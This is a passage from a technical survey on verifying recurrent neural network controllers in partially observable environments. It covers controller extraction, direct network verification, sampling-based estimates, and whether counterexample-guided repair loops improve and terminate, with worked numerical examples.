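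Simulation works for any network and needs only a simulator, not a full list of transition probabilities. Runs on a real robot don't depend on a model at all. But simulated runs have to end, so they can't show that an agent would keep patrolling forever.

### Verifying the network itself

Some methods prove properties of the recurrent network without extracting a controller. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) uses the unrolling approach mentioned earlier. Each unit in the network computes $\max(0, x)$, which linear constraints can express using a binary variable for whether the unit is active. Further constraints describe the environment. A solver then searches for a start state and a run that violate the property. If none exists, the property holds for every start state in the given range, even if there are infinitely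 many.

The researchers tested the method on a network with 16 hidden units that had learned to balance a pendulum by pushing it left or right. They checked whether the pendulum could end up too far to the left within eight steps. In one case, the solver found that it could. With the pendulum starting upright and at rest, the network pushed in the same direction three times, and the pendulum fell past the limit.

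The arrangement of the unrolled network greatly affects how long verification takes. The eight-step problems took between 4 and 12 minutes when the first layer processed all the observations at once, but less than a second when each observation entered only when the network needed it. Eight steps is still a short run, since an average delivery on Carr and colleagues' ten-by-ten grid takes about 18. Their LSTM networks also use other kinds of units, so this method doesn't apply to them directly.

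In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) avoid unrolling by computing the set of hidden states the network can reach at each step from the set at the previous step, which requires fewer variables. They can also prove that a condition $C$ holds forever. They compute a set that contains every action the network could take while $C$ holds. If every action in this set, taken in any state that satisfies $C$, leads only to states that satisfy $C$, then $C$ can never fail.

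This test is sound but can reject safe agents, because it combines every state with every action. Suppose a robot in a corridor goes left at the right end and right at the left end, so it never leaves. The set of actions contains both "left" and "right", so the test includes going right at the right end. That would take the robot out of the corridor, so the proof fails.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that the reachability problem for these systems is undecidable, so no method can settle every case. Sound methods can still cover more cases. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verified unbounded specifications for agents in standard test environments and made bounded checks about ten times faster. The paper also covers systems with several agents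 and arbitrary LTL formulas.

All these methods treat the environment as either deterministic or having several possible next states without probabilities. A pass covers every possible run, so it is stronger than a probability bound. But in the slippery delivery task, where the agent may slip sideways into an obstacle, a collision may be possible however well the agent acts. The check would then fail whether the agent succeeds with probability 0.98 or 0.5. These methods also depend on a model of the environment. Akintunde and colleagues, for example, approximated the pendulum's motion with another neural network.

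### Estimating the share of bad memories

RNN-ProVe, Marzari and Marchesini's sampling method, estimates what share of the network's possible hidden states in a given situation lead to an undesired action, such as moving into an obstacle.

Most vectors of real numbers aren't hidden states that the network can reach. RNN-ProVe therefore records pairs of environment states and hidden states during training and trains a classifier on them to recognise feasible pairs. It then draws random vectors, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to the undesired action. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed. For a total error of 5% at 99.9% confidence, with a classifier that is 99% accurate, RNN-ProVe needs about 10,400 accepted vectors, plus as many examples to test the classifier.

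On a four-by-four navigation grid, RNN-ProVe estimated that 1.42% of the feasible hidden states led to a collision. An exact method gave 1.44% but took 223 seconds, compared with 0.03 for RNN-ProVe. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87%, because most of the sampled hidden states could never occur. On a sixteen-by-sixteen grid, the exact method ran out of time after 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe gave an estimate of 0.79% with a stated error of at most 2.61%.

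That margin may be too small. The guarantee adds the classifier's error rate, 1.64% on this grid, directly to the margin. But RNN-ProVe computes its estimate from the accepted vectors, which are about 13% of those it draws. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1.64% of all vectors drawn, these errors would make up about 13% of the accepted ones.

The estimate also weights every feasible hidden state equally, however often it occurs. The violating states might make up 13% of the feasible region, as on the eight-by-eight grid, yet occur in only one run in a million, or in almost every run. So RNN-ProVe can reveal situations where the network's memory makes it unreliable, but it doesn't give a success probability.

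### Does extraction scale?

Neither extraction method in Lexpop is subject to Marzari and Marchesini's objection that discretising hidden states scales exponentially. The user caps the number of nodes in SIG, and Alergia never uses the hidden state.

With a fixed number of nodes, a more complex network no longer leads to a larger controller, but it may lead to a less faithful one, as in the gap between network and controller on avoid-large. Lower fidelity affects the controller's value but not the proof, since the check gives the correct value even when the controller imitates the network poorly.

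Marzari and Marchesini also object that existing methods need an explicit model of the environment and often return only "safe" or "unsafe". The need for a model limits both Carr and colleagues' loop and Lexpop to environments that someone can describe in full. The objection about "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts doesn't apply to a checked controller, because the model checker returns a probability. The RNN-ProVe experiments used networks with only 4 to 32 recurrent units, so they don't show how the method performs on large networks.

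### Replaying violations on the network

An extracted machine can also help prove that the network itself is faulty. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) do this in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. Like Weiss and colleagues, they use active learning to build a finite automaton that imitates the network, but they check it against the required property during learning.

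Suppose the network should never accept a string with two b's in a row, and the current automaton accepts "abb". The method runs the network on "abb". If the network also accepts it, the violation is real. If the network rejects it, the violation is spurious, and the learning algorithm uses the string to correct the automaton.

If the automaton satisfies the property, the method compares it with the network on random strings. If the two differ on a string, the method again uses the difference to correct the automaton. If it finds no difference, it accepts the network, but only with statistical confidence.

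The automaton can also help explain a violation. If the path to a violation contains a loop, one can repeat the loop to get longer strings, such as "aabb" and "aaabb", and test these on the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call this pumping. If the network wrongly accepts many of the longer strings, the error is probably systematic.

In Carr and colleagues' loop, a passed check gives an exact result for a controller that can replace the network in a random environment. A pass in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' method proves less, because it gives only statistical evidence about the network and doesn't model an environment. Their method proves more when a check fails, since every violation it returns is a proven fault of the network. A failed check in Carr and colleagues' loop proves only that the controller falls short, and the network may still have no faults.

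The POMDP loop could include this kind of replay, with a set of failing runs instead of a single string. The probability that the network follows a given run is the product of the model's transition probabilities and the network's action probabilities along that run. Feeding the history to the network gives the action probabilities.

In the running example, suppose the check rejects a one-node controller that always goes up. Its only run goes from $u$ through $v$ to $f$. If the network goes up with probability 0.9 on the first blue and 0.3 on the second, it follows this run with probability 0.27. This run alone proves that the network fails with probability above 0.1 and so misses the requirement. If that probability were 0.02, the run would not prove that the network misses the requirement, and the extraction might have caused the rejection.

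Adding up the probabilities of successful runs can prove that the network meets the requirement, without extracting a controller. If the network goes up on the first blue with probability 0.97 and down on the second with probability 0.96, it reaches the goal with probability 0.93, which meets the bound of 0.9. In a large model, though, the probability is usually spread over far too many runs to add up.

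## Whether the loop improves and terminates

A controller that passes the check is equally good whether the loop found it in one round or in a hundred. But anyone who starts the loop also wants to know whether it will get there, and there are four different claims one could make about that:

- The loop stops.
- If a satisfying controller exists, the loop stops with one.
- Every round produces a better controller than the round before.
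- The controllers' values approach the best possible value.

A cap on the number of rounds makes any loop stop, with or without a result. Steady improvement doesn't guarantee success either. If the required success probability is 0.9 and a loop starts at 0.80 and gains 0.04, then 0.02, then 0.01, with the gain halving each round, it stays below 0.88. Approaching the best possible value is a stronger property than steady improvement. If that value is 0.95, the loop must eventually meet the requirement, but if it is exactly 0.9, the loop may keep getting closer without ever reaching it.

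### What undecidability rules out

Carr and colleagues call their method "naturally incomplete" because the problem is undecidable. The theorem of Madani and colleagues rules out a procedure that always stops and correctly determines whether a satisfying controller exists, but not one that finds such a controller whenever it exists and otherwise runs forever.

For reachability, one such procedure checks all deterministic controllers in order of size, starting with those that have one node. If some policy reaches the goal with probability greater than 0.9, the procedure finds a satisfying controller after finitely many checks. This is because the policy's probability of reaching the goal within $T$ steps rises towards its full probability as $T$ grows, so it exceeds 0.9 for some finite $T$. Some deterministic policy does at least as well within those $T$ steps. It only has to distinguish finitely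 many histories of up to $T$ steps, so a finite controller with one node per history can carry it out.

If no policy succeeds with probability above 0.9, this search never ends. Recognising every such case is undecidable, so the loop can't always report that a task is impossible. When the loop misses a controller that does exist, the cause is how it searches, not undecidability.

Checking the next controller on the list in every hundredth round would make the loop complete in this sense, but it would hardly help because the list is far too long.

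### How the published loops stop

The 2019 loop of Carr and colleagues stops after a set number of rounds, or once the progress between rounds falls below a user-chosen threshold. The 2021 procedure of Carr and colleagues limits how often it generates new training data. rFSCNet, the loop for interval models, runs for at most 50 rounds, and the robust loop of Hudák and colleagues runs until it reaches a time limit. Any of these limits can end a run before a controller meets the requirement.

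The progress threshold can also end a run too early. If the network goes up with high confidence after every history, the entropy test leads to more memory, which doesn't improve the result. With the 2019 threshold added, the 2021 procedure would stop after the first extra node, without retraining the network.

### A repair that makes the controller worse

After a failed check, the linear program of Carr and colleagues uses a one-step lookahead to compute new action probabilities for an observation. In the running example, it raises the probability of "up" on blue from 1/2 to 2/3, which lowers the true success probability from 1/4 to 2/9.

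It doesn't. If the controller currently goes up with probability $p$, the checked value of $v$ is $1-p$. The program balances the two blue states, so its new probability $x$ satisfies

$$x(1-p) = 1-x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

Starting from $p = 1/2$, repeated use gives the following values.

| Times applied | Probability of "up" | Predicted success from the worse state | True success from $u$ |
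|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4/25 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 1/12 | 11/144 |

After $n$ applications, the true success probability is $(n+1)/(n+2)^2$, which tends to 0. The program still predicts an improvement every time because it uses the old value of $v$. It predicts 1/3 when the controller's true value is 1/4, then 1/4 when the true value is 2/9.

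In the limit the controller always goes up. The value of $v$ is then 0, so the predicted worst case is 0 for every choice at blue, which gives the program no basis for choosing between them.

This calculation doesn't appear in the papers of Carr and colleagues, and it isolates one step of their loop. In the full procedure, the linear program only shapes the training data for a network that has memory and may learn to treat the two blues differently. The results in their experiments rose over ten rounds. But they describe the step as a local improvement "without any guarantees on the global behavior", and the example shows how bad that behavior can be.

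### When a local change is safe

Let $V(s,n)$ be the checked success probability of the old controller from each pair of state and memory node. Let $P'$ be the transition probabilities of the Markov chain that the changed controller induces. The change can't lower the success probability if two conditions hold:

1. For every pair that the new chain can reach, $\sum_{s',n'} P'(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle)\,V(s',n') \ge V(s,n)$.
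2. The new chain reaches the goal or a failure state with probability 1.

The reason is clear from tracking the old value $V$ along a run of the new controller. By the inequality, the expected value of $V$ never falls from one step to the next, so it always stays at least as high as at the start. Almost every run eventually ends, either at the goal, where $V$ is 1, or at failure, where $V$ is 0. The expected value therefore tends to the new controller's success probability, which must be at least the old controller's.

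When a repair changes the action probabilities for one node and one observation, the inequality has to hold for every reachable state the agent could be in at that point, so that none of them loses one-step value. An agent that sees the state doesn't have this difficulty, because it can improve its choice in one state without changing its choices in the others.

Runs of the new controller must also end, because a change can satisfy the inequality and still lower the success probability. Suppose an agent in state $w$ can "go", which reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and fails otherwise, or "wait", which leaves it in $w$. The old controller always goes, so $V(w) = 0.9$. Waiting has a one-step value of $V(w) = 0.9$, so always waiting satisfies the inequality, but a controller that always waits never reaches the goal. If the new controller instead waits with probability 0.99 and goes with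 probability 0.01, its runs end with probability 1 and its success probability is still 0.9.

When a requirement limits the probability of a crash, the reversed inequality is enough by itself, because an agent that waits forever in $w$ doesn't crash.

In the running example with one node, the inequality at $u$ becomes $x(1-p) \ge p(1-p)$, so $x \ge p$ unless $p = 1$. At $v$ it becomes $1-x \ge 1-p$, so $x \le p$. Unless $p = 1$, the only choice that satisfies both is to leave $p$ unchanged. This is the right choice at $p = 1/2$, because no one-node controller does better than 1/4. But the test is too strict at $p = 0.9$, where lowering $p$ to 1/2 would raise the success probability from 0.09 to 0.25 at $u$ and from 0.1 to 0.5 at $v$. The change fails the test because the inequality at $u$ still uses the old value of $v$. A loop restricted to changes that pass this test would never make the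 controller worse, but it could get stuck at a bad one.

Memory makes more changes safe. Suppose a two-node controller switches to node 1 after the first blue, and its initial policy chooses "up" or "down" with equal probability in both nodes. Node 1 acts only in $v$, so changing it to "always down" is safe and raises the success probability from 1/4 to 1/2. Changing node 0 to "always up" is then also safe and raises it to 1.

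The linear program would enforce the inequality if it maximised the smallest gain over the old value instead of the smallest new value. The old probabilities always give a gain of 0, so the best gain can't be negative. With $p = 1/2$ in the one-node example, this version would leave the controller unchanged instead of moving it to 2/3. The next model check would still have to confirm that runs end.

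### Between the repair and the next check

Even when a change is safe, the network must learn the new choice from sampled runs before the model checker can check its effect on the extracted controller, and the network may not reproduce that choice exactly.

Extraction must then preserve the change in the controller. If extraction loses about 0.03, as on Lexpop's largest single-POMDP benchmark, and the loss varies from round to round, it can hide a repair that gains 0.02.

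A round of the loop is certain to help only if the repair gains more than retraining and extraction lose. The safety conditions apply to the action probabilities before retraining, and the published loops do not limit the losses from retraining or extraction.

### Keeping the best controller

There is a cheap way to make sure that the reported value never falls. If $V_i$ is the verified value of the controller from round $i$, the loop can store the best controller so far and report

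$$M_i = \max(V_1, \dots, V_i).$$

The best value so far can't decrease or exceed 1, so it converges, though possibly to a value below the requirement. If the linear program's choices in the running example were the controllers, the best value so far would stay at 1/4 while the latest value fell towards 0.

Most of the published loops already save the best controller they find. rFSCNet saves the one with the lowest upper bound on the cost, so another controller from the same run may have a lower true cost. Robust Lexpop's pseudocode doesn't save the best controller, although doing so would add almost no computation because the loop already computes every controller's robust value.

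Storing a controller protects the result but doesn't improve the search, which continues from the latest network. VESPA, the loop for decision trees, rejects trees that verify worse than the current one, so a bad round doesn't spoil the next. But this rule also prevents the loop from reaching a much better policy if the only way there is through worse ones.

### Trying every small controller

If the number of nodes is fixed and the controller may not randomise, only finitely many controllers exist, and checking them all settles the question. A deterministic controller with $k$ nodes has to specify an action and a next node for each of its $k|Z|$ combinations of node and observation. There are $k|A|$ ways to fill in each entry, which makes

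$$(k|A|)^{k|Z|}$$

controllers. In the running example, blue is the only observation at which the agent has a choice, so there are 2 controllers with one node and 16 with two. Both one-node controllers always fail, and 2 of the 16 always succeed.

The number of deterministic controllers grows too fast for an exhaustive search to work on benchmarks. Lexpop's maze-10 has 4 actions and 22 observations, and SIG extracted a three-node controller for it. There are $12^{66}$ deterministic controllers of that size, about $1.7 \cdot 10^{71}$. At a billion checks per second, the search would take about $5 \cdot 10^{54}$ years. It would also miss controllers that randomise, which can do better with the same number of nodes, as the one-node controllers in the running example show.

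PAYNT, which finds the worst model in the robust loops, can also search for controllers without checking them one at a time. It starts with all deterministic controllers of a given size and lets every open choice vary from state to state, even where the agent can't tell the states apart. This gives an MDP whose best value is at least that of every controller in the group. If this value is too low, PAYNT discards the group. If the MDP's best choices agree across states the agent can't tell apart, they form a controller. Otherwise PAYNT splits the group at a choice where they disagree and examines the parts separately.

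In the running example with one node, the MDP can go up in $u$ and down in $v$, so the bound is 1, but these are different actions for the same observation, blue. The split produces one group that goes up on blue and one that goes down. Both have value 0, which proves that no deterministic one-node controller works.

PAYNT's search must end, because there are finitely many controllers of a given size and every split makes the groups smaller. It ends with a satisfying controller or a proof that none of that size exists. The recurrent loop can't give such a proof, since its controllers may randomise and it keeps no record of what it has excluded. In the worst case, though, PAYNT has to keep splitting until each group contains a single controller. SAYNT relies partly on such a search, and Hudák and colleagues attribute its weaker results on large models to the size of the controllers and the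 number of beliefs it has to explore.

### Counterexamples that stay valid

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method for writing programs automatically, also terminates by permanently excluding candidates. A learner proposes a program, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program is wrong. The learner then proposes a program that is correct on all the inputs found so far.

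Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, study when this kind of search converges. It always converges if there are finitely many candidate programs and every answer from the verifier gives the learner new information, but it may not converge if there are infinitely many candidates.

Even a finite search can be slow. Jha and Seshia show that the number of counterexamples needed is at least the teaching dimension of the set of candidates, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to identify whichever candidate is correct. Suppose at most one of 100 switches works, and each example reveals whether one switch does. If none works, even a helpful teacher needs all 100 examples to show it.

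In the loop for a single POMDP, a critical pair describes a weakness of the current controller, so it doesn't exclude anything permanently. A CEGIS counterexample, by contrast, is a case that every correct program must handle. In the running example, the one-node controller that always goes up has the critical pair $\langle v, 0\rangle$, but the two-node controller that solves the task never enters that pair. The pair also doesn't show which action would have been right. Retraining may undo what the network learned earlier, and the next extraction can return a controller that the check has already rejected, as in the endless retraining that the entropy test can cause.

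The robust loop for hidden-model POMDPs is much closer to CEGIS. Its counterexample is a model on which every acceptable controller has to meet the requirement. If the learner could always find a controller that meets the requirement on all models in the buffer, or report that there is none, each failed check would add a new model. A set of 3,200 models would then allow at most 3,200 failed checks. This bound would hold if the loop added any model on which the controller fails, not just the worst one.

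In the two-model example where the agent chooses between left and right, suppose the policy must earn an expected reward of at least 0.5 in both models. The learner first sees only model L and goes left. The check fails and returns model R. The only policy that meets the requirement in both models chooses left and right with equal probability. Training on both models ends the loop after this one failed check, whereas training only on the latest model makes the policy switch between left and right forever.

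Robust Lexpop is more like a learner with limited memory, because old models in its buffer soon have almost no influence on training. Jha and Seshia consider a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct example the learner has already seen. They show that this restriction reduces what a learner can learn if it can store everything. A learner with limited memory can no longer learn some programs, but it can learn others that it couldn't learn from arbitrary counterexamples.

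### Infinitely many ways to fail

An interval model contains infinitely many POMDPs, so the argument that each one can fail only once no longer limits the number of rounds. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses a similar problem for networks without a POMDP. A network with parameters $\theta$ must satisfy $g(\theta, x) \ge 0$ for every input $x$ in an infinite set. Each round minimises an objective, such as the training loss, over $\theta$, subject to this constraint at all counterexamples found so far. A verifier then returns the input that violates the constraint most, and the algorithm stops if no input violates it.

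If it stops, the result is a minimiser of the full problem. Whether it stops depends on the model:

- It always stops if $g$ is linear in the input and the inputs form a bounded region with flat sides. The worst input can then only be one of finitely many corners, and once a corner has become a constraint, it can't be violated again. This covers linear regression.
- It also stops for single neurons of common types if the inputs form a box. There $g$ only rises or only falls as one input changes with the others fixed, so some corner is always among the worst inputs.
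- It may run forever if the set of inputs is unbounded. The proof uses an unusual network design, or a standard one in which only a single parameter may change.
- For full neural networks with bounded inputs, the case that matters most in practice, the question is open. The worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever the parameters change.

Whether the loop terminates can also depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. In one of the paper's examples, the learner minimizes $|\theta|$ subject to $\theta - x \ge 0$ for all $x$ between 0 and 1, so the solution is $\theta = 1$. A verifier that returns the worst input gives $x = 1$, and the loop finishes in the next round. A verifier that may return any violation could give $1/6$, then $1/4$, then $3/10$, continuing towards $1/2$. The learner raises $\theta$ to match each time, so every round is an improvement, but $\theta$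 never gets past $1/2$.

This bad case didn't occur in experiments. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for tasks such as digit recognition and aircraft control with two verifiers, one that stops at the first violation and one that finds the worst. For the larger networks, repair with the worst violations often succeeded in fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that stopping at the first violation was usually faster overall.

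When only the corners matter, one can write down the constraints for every corner at the start and skip the loop. Boetius and colleagues did this for linear regression models used in database indexing. With the tighter of two error bounds, 72% of the models met their specification, compared with 58% and 30% for two earlier counterexample-guided methods.

The argument about corners doesn't hold for controllers with memory on interval models, because the worst case can lie inside an interval. Suppose a robot crosses the same slippery cell twice, in different memory nodes, and crashes only if it slips the first time and not the second. If the slip probability is $x$ each time, the crash probability is $x(1-x)$. When $x$ can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, the worst case is 0.25 at $x = 0.5$, compared with 0.21 at $x = 0.3$ and 0.16 at $x = 0.8$.

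### Asking for a margin

The loop still terminates if the learner always finds parameters that satisfy every counterexample so far by a fixed margin, $g(\theta, x) \ge m > 0$, and $g$ never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Each new violation must then lie more than $m/L$ away from all earlier ones, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart.

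With a margin of 0.1 in the example above, each counterexample exceeds the previous one by more than 0.1, so there can be at most ten, whichever ones the verifier returns. However, the margin may also push $\theta$ as high as 1.1.

The same reasoning applies to a POMDP with one unknown slip probability. Over 100 steps, changing this probability by $d$ changes a controller's success probability by at most $100d$. Suppose the requirement is 0.9 and the learner achieves 0.95 on every model collected so far. Each new failing model's slip probability must then differ from all earlier ones by more than 0.0005. If the slip probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4, at most 600 checks can fail. This limit grows exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities. It also holds only if the learner always achieves 0.95 on the collected models, which neither imitation nor PPO guarantees.

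Practice remains far from such a theorem, as a more recent loop shows. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) trains functions that mark a region of states where a controller can keep the system despite any small disturbances. The verifier either proves that the function is valid everywhere or returns a state where it may not be. The loop adds this state to the training set and starts the next round from the current parameters.

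Unlike the recurrent loop, Shakhesi and colleagues' loop keeps all its counterexamples and runs the verifier only when the training loss is exactly 0 on every stored state. If training doesn't reach zero loss, it restarts from new parameters, and it may keep restarting forever. Shakhesi and colleagues prove that zero loss makes the function valid on the stored states, but not that the whole loop terminates, and they stop it at a time limit. The loop produced verified functions in about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and in about 12 minutes for a cart with a pole.

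### Approaching the optimum

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, extracts a decision tree from a neural network in the style of DAgger, using the network as the expert and giving more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. It comes with a guarantee about the policy's value, but not about stopping.

The guarantee rests on an identity. Let $V^*_t(s)$ be the network's expected reward from state $s$ at step $t$, and $Q^*_t(s,a)$ its expected reward if it first takes action $a$. For a tree $\pi$ that acts for $T$ steps,

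$$V^*_1(s_1) - V^{\pi}_1(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_t(s_t) - Q^*_t(s_t, \pi(s_t))\big],$$

where the expectation is over the states that the tree itself visits. If the tree loses $\epsilon$ per step on average, its total reward is therefore $T\epsilon$ below the network's. VIPER's theorem states that after enough rounds, with high probability, one of the trees comes within about $T\epsilon$ of the network, up to a constant, where $\epsilon$ is the average loss of the best available tree on the collected data.

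The theorem relies on a fixed teacher and on a student that sees the same state as the teacher, and the recurrent loop has neither. In RockSample, a loss based on the full-information teacher's values would never reward checking a rock. An agent that can't see which rocks are good also can't achieve the teacher's value, so $\epsilon$ can't fall to 0 and a poor controller may still satisfy the bound. The theorem also doesn't address whether the controller meets a specification. VIPER verifies a tree after extracting it, and doesn't train further if the check fails.

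Some methods converge to the best value under partial observability for a class of problems called Goal-POMDPs, and researchers have recently extended them to games. Hudák and colleagues point out that these methods work with beliefs, which limits their performance in practice, and that they don't carry over directly to hidden-model POMDPs.
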